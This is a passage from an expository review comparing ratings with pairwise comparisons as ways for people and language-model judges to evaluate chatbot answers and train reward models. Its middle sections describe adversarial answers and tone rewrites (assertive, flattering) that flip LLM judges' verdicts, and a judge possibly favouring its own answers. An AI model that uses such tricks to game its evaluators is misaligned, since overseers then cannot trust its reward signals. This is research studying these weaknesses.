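NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides ratings and comparisons of the same answers on a larger scale. Annotators saw two answers, rated each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose the better one on a six-step scale that ran from the first being much better to the second being much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie. The correlation between the gap in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference was 0.90.

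Agreement was much closer than in the other two studies, but the study's design made that more likely. A person who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 is unlikely to then prefer the one rated 2. The researchers also used only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time, so some tied ratings hide differences that people can see.

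The choice of datasets can decide which format appears more reliable. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref's comparisons and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's ratings, which seems to favour ratings. But the direct preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering, which seems to favour comparisons. Comparing the two HelpSteer2 figures is better because they come from largely the same answers. It isn't fully fair, since Zhang and colleagues included pairs that had been dropped from HelpSteer2 because the raters disagreed.

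Disagreement about individual pairs doesn't necessarily change which model wins. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts comparing the same MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Experts and crowdworkers also disagreed substantially about individual pairs, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

Newer systems write long research reports, which are much harder to judge than Alpaca's short answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank sets of three reports from systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research. In part of the study, the experts first marked irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the question and checked some of its citations. This took about 90 minutes per set, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for ranking alone.

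One expert's rankings most closely followed the scores that expert gave for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims. People who agree on every separate score can therefore still choose different reports. The study doesn't show how often an overall rating would contradict a choice, because the experts never gave overall ratings.

In the main ranking task, two experts gave the same result for 55% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs that only one expert calls a tie get half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. They probably gave these pairs full credit, in which case the experts named opposite winners for about 17% of pairs, close to the 19% for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students.

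AI companies may already have the data for a larger test of how closely scores match choices. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from Cohere, describes annotators who score two answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them. About 65 people contributed to each evaluation of 800 samples. The report uses the choices to calculate win rates but doesn't compare them with the scores. The two would probably match more closely than if they were collected days apart, because the same person gives both in one sitting.

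## Language models as judges: scores versus comparisons

Human judgments of chatbot answers are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get many judgments from language models instead. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues established this approach in 2023, when they had GPT-4 judge other models' answers to 80 questions from the MT-Bench test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4's judgments matched people's well overall, but that it favoured longer answers and was influenced by the order in which answers appeared. Like people, model judges can rate answers individually or compare them in pairs, methods researchers usually call pointwise and pairwise judging.

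### How a model scores and compares answers

To get a score, the developer gives the judge a request, one answer and an instruction such as "rate the response from 1 to 9". The judge may write its reasoning before it gives a number. The developer has the judge score the other answer in a separate prompt, then takes the answer with the higher score as the better one.

A language model gives every possible next piece of text, or token, a probability before it picks one. The printed score therefore leaves out some of what the model has computed. Suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities:

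| | 6 | 7 | 8 | Printed score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |

The printed scores tie because 7 is the most likely number for both answers. The developer can break the tie by weighting each number k by its probability P(k):

score = Σ k × P(k)

To get a comparison, the developer puts both answers in one prompt and asks which is better, sometimes with a tie option. Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so developers usually ask twice, swapping the order. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If its choice changes, the result is a tie, which happened in nearly half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' study. The developer can instead average the probabilities from the two orders. For example, a judge might give A a 90% chance of being better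 when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. These choices contradict each other, but the average of 65% still favours A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested these options on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known winners. A tie earned half a point. The table gives each judge's best accuracy by each method, with or without written reasoning:

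| | Printed scores | Averaged scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 63.9% |

Averaging helped every judge, mostly by breaking ties. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its averaged scores picked the right answer in 72% of those. Because a tie earns half credit, breaking these ties added nearly four points, almost all of the improvement from 84.0% to 88.0%. Averaging helps less when the judge reasons first, because it then usually strongly favors one score.

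GPT-4o did best with comparisons, while the three small judges did best with averaged scores. Wang and colleagues think only a capable judge can make good use of seeing both answers. A test that measures comparisons only against printed scores, not averaged ones, will make comparisons look better than they are.

### When the scores tie

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how common ties can be. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different numbers, and two answers to the same request tied 67% of the time. The reference scores, which Landesberg used as the standard for quality, tied 16% of the time.

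Ties matter when a developer wants the best of several answers, because the choice between tied answers is random. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5 looked better on the usual check, with a correlation of 0.47 between its scores and the reference scores. But much of that correlation came from requests whose four answers were all good or all bad, and among answers to the same request it was only 0.27.

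Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly:

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when naming a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference scores favoured one. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for the smallest differences in quality to 94% for the largest. GPT-5 could often tell the answers apart, but its scores didn't show the difference. The same happens when people rate tones and lengths that they can tell apart.

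The size of the advantage is less certain. The reference scores only approximate quality, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Landesberg also used printed scores, and averaging over token probabilities instead might have recovered some of the lost differences.

The advantage also disappeared in a stricter test, in which GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers. Comparisons did worse than scores once Landesberg accounted for the amount of text the model processed. A small pilot with GPT-5 had the same result. Using a better judge may help as much as changing the format. On a sample of 500 requests, GPT-5.2's scores alone captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% for GPT-4.1-mini.

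### Answers that look better than they are

The main argument for scores is that comparisons make some judges easier to mislead. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 1,131 ordinary judgments from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instructions and the other looks impressive but doesn't. In one pair, the task is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

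| | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better with comparisons on ordinary pairs and with scores on adversarial pairs. But on the 319 adversarial pairs, the gap was only six pairs for GPT-4o, compared with 52 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

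The two halves of the table also use different scoring methods. For the ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues used printed scores and allowed ties, so a tied score presumably counted as wrong whenever people had picked a winner. GPT-4o's 52.3% may therefore reflect tied scores more than poor judgment. For the adversarial pairs, they averaged scores over token probabilities and allowed no ties. They used this second method on another 358 ordinary pairs, and comparisons still did better than scores. With GPT-4o, the lead was under four points (93.9% against 90.2%) instead of 17, though with GPT-3.5-Turbo it was still 12. Those pairs were also easier, so the scoring method may not explain the whole change.

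GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the right answer in only 36% of adversarial comparisons. Noise alone can't explain this, since random choices would be right half the time. The model apparently gave superficial qualities more weight when judging the answers together. In Hsee's experiments, seeing two dictionaries together helped people notice the number of entries, which was useful information. The same change in attention can make judgments worse when the most noticeable difference is irrelevant.

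Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in RewardBench's Chat Hard category. GPT-4o was about equally accurate with averaged scores (79.8%) and comparisons (79.4%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with scores (58.8%) than with comparisons (52.3%).

Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to explain their comparisons. In 64 of 100 wrong decisions, the explanation correctly described the weaker answer's faults, but the judge still chose that answer. The researchers therefore had judges critique each answer in a separate prompt before comparing the two. This raised accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. On ordinary pairs, accuracy changed little, except for a drop of about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

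### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether changing an answer's tone could change which answer a judge prefers. They first recorded each judge's preferences between pairs of MT-Bench answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. It was told not to change the facts or correct mistakes. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

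About 35% of comparisons flipped, but only 9% of preferences derived from scores did. The figures were similar for all three changes of tone and all four judges (small and large versions of Llama and Qwen). The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may have come from the rewording rather than the tone.

This way of counting flips may favour scores. If two answers score 6 and 5, and the rewrite raises the 5 to a 6, the new tone has influenced the judge, but the resulting tie doesn't appear to count as a flip. Comparisons rarely end in a tie, so the same influence is more likely to change the winner.

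The published figures don't show how much ties lower the 9%. Tripathi and colleagues measured ties on a different set, in which both answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well. Scores tied on 85 to 93% of those pairs and comparisons on 2 to 7%. The researchers describe averaging scores over token probabilities, which should make exact ties rare, but they don't explain why there were so many. If the MT-Bench scores were unrounded averages, ties would have had little effect on the 9%.

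Another of their experiments gave each request three formatting rules that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three rules, and the other broke one, two or three of them. When GPT-4 made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores barely changed. Ties didn't count as correct in this experiment, so they can't explain why scores did better.

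The formatting tests also show that a tie can be the right result. When both answers followed all the rules, judges that compared them nearly always named a winner, even though they were told to consider only the rules. Tied scores in these cases were correct, while GPT-5's tied scores in Landesberg's study often hid real differences. A high tie rate alone therefore doesn't show that scores are failing.

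Tone can also affect a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and had the judges evaluate them again. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but less in the one based on scores.

### Asking the same question fifty times

In June 2026, Yagubyan measured how often a language model judge changes its verdict on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The "flip rate" is the share of a pair's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight pairs above 20%.

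The order of the answers was random each time, so these flips reflect both order effects and ordinary variation between runs. Some of that variation comes from randomness built into how chatbots normally generate text. With this randomness turned off, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer, because "answer A" won most of the votes for 21 of the 29 pairs. This is hard to interpret, since a judge that always chose the first answer would split its votes evenly between the two answers when the order is random. GPT-4o-mini also wrote answer A, so it may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

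The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons exaggerate differences that barely exist. But the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to separate them. In almost a third of cases, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times even though the answers were shown in random order. This is strong evidence that the judge's preference was real, but not that it was correct.

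Single scores were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If errors are independent and we ignore rounding, an answer that is better by 0.36 points on average would get the higher of two single scores about 66% of the time. This estimate is rough because the gap varied between pairs. A single comparison matched the majority verdict 87% of the time, which suggests that comparisons were more repeatable than scores here.

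On average, a majority vote over three comparisons was enough to match the 50-run verdict 90% of the time, and 11 comparisons were enough for 95%. But repetition can't remove a judge's lasting biases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

### Order effects and cycles

A judge can be strongly biased by order and still produce a useful ranking. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table gives results for four of them on the reading texts, where people's own comparisons provided the correct ranking:

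| | Same choice in both orders | Same choice, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice, furthest quarter | Correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

When the order of the two texts was swapped, Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 78% of pairs, always picking whichever text came first. Those pairs counted as ties. Its choices on the remaining pairs ranked the texts nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano's choices, which were far more consistent.

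Mistakes on close pairs do less damage to a ranking than mistakes on far pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, if A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, A should win 55% of the time, so a win for B has little effect on the estimated scores. If A's score is 3 higher, A should win 95% of the time, and a win for B pulls the scores strongly in the wrong direction. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text type, a judge's consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which could be due to chance. Twelve data points from school texts are limited evidence about chatbot answers, where the differences are often small.

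The direction of the bias also depends on the task. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for reading texts but only 3% for essays. A developer can't correct this by always subtracting a bonus for coming first, so it is safer to judge each pair in both orders.

A more serious inconsistency is a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brocai and Becker found none for any of their judges. Between 4% and 29% of triples were inconsistent in a milder way, usually because A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This pattern is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice.

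Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found inconsistent preferences in 4 to 8% of triples for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Picking winners at random would produce cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in 25% of triples.

When a judge's preferences are inconsistent, a leaderboard that compares every model with the same opponent can rank the models differently depending on the opponent. GPT-4o had a slightly higher win rate than an earlier GPT-4 model when the opponent was Llama-3-70B (68% versus 67%), but a lower one when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus (68% versus 72%). Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other model and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the ranking's correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964.

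The number of cycles also depends on how researchers count small preferences. Brocai and Becker treated a choice that changed with the order of the two options as a tie, which removes many contradictions. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted any probability above 50% as a win and found cycles in the judgments of eight small open models. For one quality of dialogue replies, they report an average cycle rate of 0.44. With six replies and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 triples can be cycles, a rate of 0.40, so the reported figure is either a mistake or includes contradictions between the two orders.

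Qian and colleagues used consistency to decide how much each judge should count. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each judge k its own noise level σ_k:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)/σ_k)

The model estimates σ_k from the comparisons alone, without human labels. For summaries, this raised the panel's average correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. But the model can't detect a bias that most of the judges share. If most judges consistently prefer longer answers, the model will treat those judges as reliable.

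### The choice of number scale

Scores depend on a decision that comparisons avoid, which is the range of numbers. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers, criteria and judge the same but tried 13 number scales. They then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. These are some of GPT-5-mini's scores for its own answers to 500 difficult requests:

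| Scale | Average after conversion | Answers that moved more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4% |

Unusual ranges changed scores the most, partly because the judge tended to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers across six tests a score of 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. When the judge was told to give excellent answers the maximum score, the share of answers whose scores moved more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% for the 500 difficult requests.

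With ordinary scales, the problem was instead that many answers got the same score. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 79% of answers across the six tests. At that rate, two answers picked at random would both get a 5 about 62% of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured changes in scores, but scores can change without affecting which of two answers ranks higher, as when a new scale lowers every score by the same amount. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of levels on a scale may affect this order less than it affects the scores. When they replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the accuracy of averaged scores fell only from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties in GPT-4o's printed scores rose from 17% to 20% of pairs with the longer scale.

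Better judges were usually less sensitive to the scale. On science and mathematics questions, changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 13% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's. One exception was GPT-5-mini, which was more sensitive than the much weaker Qwen3-8B (23% against 16%).

### How recent the judges are

The date of a study is a poor guide to the age of its judges. Yagubyan's article came out in June 2026 but used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The most recent judges for each question were:

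| Question | Most recent judges tested |
|---|---|
| Do number scales change scores? | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus |
| Do order effects and cycles spoil rankings? | Small models such as GPT-5.4-mini |
| Do comparisons recover differences hidden by tied scores? | GPT-5 |
| Do verdicts change between runs? | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Do adversarial answers mislead comparisons more than scores? | GPT-4o |
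| Does a change of tone flip comparisons more than scores? | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B |

The strongest evidence for comparisons therefore comes from newer judges than the strongest evidence for scores. The weakness to adversarial answers was much smaller in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it may have shrunk further since. The effect of tone did not consistently shrink with model size. The larger Llama model's comparisons flipped more often than the smaller one's (38% against 33%), while the larger Qwen model's flipped less often (32% against 38%).

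## What reward models learn from each format

Developers who have collected thousands of scores or choices, from people or from a language model, train a reward model to reproduce them. Training adjusts the model step by step to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far its outputs are from the judgments. For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, and s is the judge's rating. For comparisons, the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

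loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where y_w is the answer the judge chose and y_l is the one the judge rejected. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31.

### Levels, gaps and trade-offs

Suppose a judge sees two answers to each of two requests. One request asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the other asks for the goldfish poem:

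| | Rating (1 to 7) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, accurate answer | 7 | chosen |
| Medicines, dangerous answer | 1 | rejected |
| Poem, regular couplets | 5 | chosen |
| Poem, looser rhymes | 4 | rejected |

A model trained on the ratings can learn all four numbers, while one trained on the choices learns only that the first answer in each pair should score higher. Scores of 1 and 0 for the medicines and 101 and 100 for the poems fit the choices as well as 1 and 0 for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a model trained on choices on unseen pairs instead of treating its raw scores as a measure of quality. The lack of an absolute scale does no harm when a developer only wants the best of several answers to one request, but it matters when the developer wants to discard every answer below some standard.

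The choices also don't show how large the gaps are. Thurstone's method, which measures a gap by the share of wins, would not help much here, because nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, and would also choose a poem over the same poem with a spelling mistake.

The gaps matter when a developer has to decide between two chatbots. Suppose the first gives the accurate medical answer and the looser poem, and the second gives the dangerous answer and the couplets. Each wins one comparison, but the first chatbot's ratings total 11 and the second's total 6. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that learns only from choices can always find the better chatbot. Two developers could agree on every choice even though one cares more about medicine and the other about poems. Their data would be identical, so any such method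 would give them the same chatbot, which would be wrong for one of them. Such trade-offs occurred when Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on choices. Its loss fell overall but rose on 27 of 100 test examples.

Ordinary ratings only partly solve this problem. A judge might give a terrible poem a 1, the same rating as dangerous medical advice. The two developers could also agree on every rating, because a quality scale doesn't measure how much each request matters.

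### Picking the best of 64 answers

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments of Alpaca-7B's answers. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each one separately. A tie counted as half a win.

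When people compared the answers, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers, the ratings model improved on random choice by 5 points and the comparisons model by 4.3.

The rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points when people rated responses. With 553 instructions, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points, so this lead could easily be chance. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people compared responses, which is about two standard errors and fairly good evidence of a real lead. People's judgments therefore show a lead in one format and no clear difference in the other, rather than a reversal. Noisier ratings with more ties could produce the same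 pattern by shrinking a real lead.

The case for a reversal is stronger when GPT-3.5 does the judging. Bansal and colleagues ran several variations, and the table gives the comparison-trained model's lead in percentage points:

| | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, people judging | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Smaller reward models, GPT-3.5 judging | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to choices for training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
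| Alpaca retrained on the picks, GPT-3.5 judging | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, each reward model did better in the format it was trained on. The third row uses the same loss for both reward models, so the choice of loss can't fully explain this. But in the last three rows, GPT-3.5 supplied both the training data and the final verdicts. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's ratings can learn the quirks of those ratings and then pick answers that GPT-3.5 will rate highly. People don't necessarily share these quirks, which may be why their verdicts reversed less clearly between formats. A developer who tests in only one format still risks favouring the reward model trained on that format.

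The two reward models had about the same amount of usable training data. There were 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, but GPT-3.5 tied about 47% of the pairs, and the comparison loss couldn't use ties, which left about 24,600 comparisons. The match is less fair in other respects. Each usable comparison covers two answers, so the comparison-trained model was trained on each answer about twice on average, and the rating-trained model once. The comparisons also cost $600, while the ratings cost $150. Spending the extra $450 on ratings might not have helped much, though, because GPT-3.5 ran with its randomness turned off and would mostly have given the same ratings again.

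### Learning from 800 translations

Ratings did better than pairwise comparisons in a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, in which students judged 800 translations with similar agreement in both formats. The researchers trained one reward model to predict the average of the students' normalised ratings, and another to predict the share of students who preferred each translation in the 400 pairs. Because this is very little data, they drew about 80% of the training batches from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores.

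The researchers tested the reward models by comparing their scores for 1,314 new translations with the translation error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference version. A good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with this rate. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

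They then used each reward model to train a translation system. On BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, the system improved from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rating-trained model and to 27.8 with the comparison-trained one. The 0.3-point difference was statistically significant but small compared with the up to 7 points that training directly on reference translations could have added.

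Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the result partly to the reliability of the normalised ratings, but their own control experiment casts doubt on this. When they replaced the students' judgments with automatic scores, which have no human inconsistency, the gap was even larger, with correlations of −0.26 for ratings and −0.13 for comparisons. The way they set up the comparisons may explain part of the gap. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the automatic scores of two translations into a probability that one would win. If those scores run from 0 to 1, even a perfect translation has only a 73% chance of beating a worthless one, and most pairs come out close to 50%, which leaves the comparison-trained model little to learn from.

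Both tests also measure similarity to one reference translation, so a reward model that had learned what the students liked could do badly if they liked good translations worded differently from the reference.

### When biased ratings do worse

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* explains mathematically why comparisons might work better. Each answer has a true quality r between 0 and 1, but the judge's average rating is a distorted version of it, h(r). The distortion never changes the order of two answers on average. One example in the paper is

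h(r) = r²

which squeezes bad answers together. Answers with true qualities of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect through the noise. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the loss in quality from picking the wrong answers shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4) with n ratings. With comparisons, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Halving it can therefore take 16 times as many ratings but only about four times as many comparisons.

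Noise that occasionally produces extreme ratings can cause a further problem. A common precaution is to mark down any answer that has few ratings, in case its high average is luck. The paper shows that this precaution can fail no matter how much data the developer collects, unless the developer knows the shape of the noise as well as its size.

These results depend on an assumption that favours comparisons. The judge's ratings are distorted, but the same judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true qualities. When the researchers gave both formats the same distortion, the advantage disappeared. For two answers whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, they proved that

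ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. Ratings need fewer judgments unless σ is above 2, which is twice the length of the whole scale.

The researchers conclude that human comparisons are probably less biased, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. That is a reasonable guess, but their theorems don't test it. Their model also assumes that neither format puts two answers in the wrong order on average, which rules out reversals like the one with Hsee's music dictionaries. If judges weigh the features of an answer differently in the two formats, more data will not make the two reward models converge.

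### Graded choices and ties

A comparison can record more than a winner. The preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also have a strength m, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and the researchers tried two ways of using it:

margin loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m )

scaled loss = −m log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If one answer is much better and the model scores it 2 points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.13. The margin loss is 1.31, because it is designed to push the gap to at least about 3. The scaled loss is 0.38, as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

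Since the dataset has both ratings and comparisons of the same answers, the researchers could train on each format and test the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
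| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Training on ratings beat training on ordinary comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of the gap closed once the loss used the strength of each preference. The researchers conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the judgments. But the two formats were unusually similar in this study, because annotators rated each answer with the other one in view. The comparison data also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

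The two kinds of reward model still suit different jobs. The rating-trained model's scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use them to filter training data. The best comparison-trained model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and they can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request.

Developers often throw away ties and weak preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta's Llama team collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3 but discarded the two weakest and treated the other two as equal. They propose a loss that can use every answer:

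loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

Here d is the first answer's score minus the second's, and z is 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is better, 0.5 for a tie and around 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pushes the scores closer together. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that treats ties the same way.

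This works if the labels are right on average, meaning that 75% of people really do prefer an answer that annotators call slightly better. Liu and his co-authors suggest putting that definition in the annotators' instructions. In their experiment, the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench rose with the number of levels:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
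|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Accuracy barely changed on pairs like those in the training data. In a second test with 32,768 pairs, replacing up to three quarters of the clear choices with ties made little difference, while training on ties alone failed. Ties are worth keeping, at least when they are accurate. A larger reward model generated all the labels in both tests, so they were right on average by design. Human ties may be less informative, because a person can also choose "equal" to avoid a hard decision.

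### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two chatbot answers instead of the worse one, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took only 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Because people still compared two answers, the experiment tests the value of knowing how much better one is, not the value of rating each answer alone.

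In a small test, people also chose between two chatbots that differed on only three requests. A method trained on the prices picked a chatbot that people liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method trained on plain choices. The two methods picked different chatbots in just 48 cases.

The researchers then trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on the same pairs using either the prices or the choices. They skipped the separate reward model and adjusted the chatbot directly, so its own preference between two answers plays that role. The table shows how often it favoured the answer that people preferred:

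| | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All unseen pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Better answer differs in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Better answer differs in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on prices seems to have made the model less sensitive to style and more sensitive to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum's theory predicts. But most of the figures are close to chance, both versions scored below chance on substance, and the paper gives no margins of error. The style figures are exactly what 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9 would give, so they may come from very few pairs. The two versions also used different losses, which could explain some of the shift.

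### Length, accuracy and style

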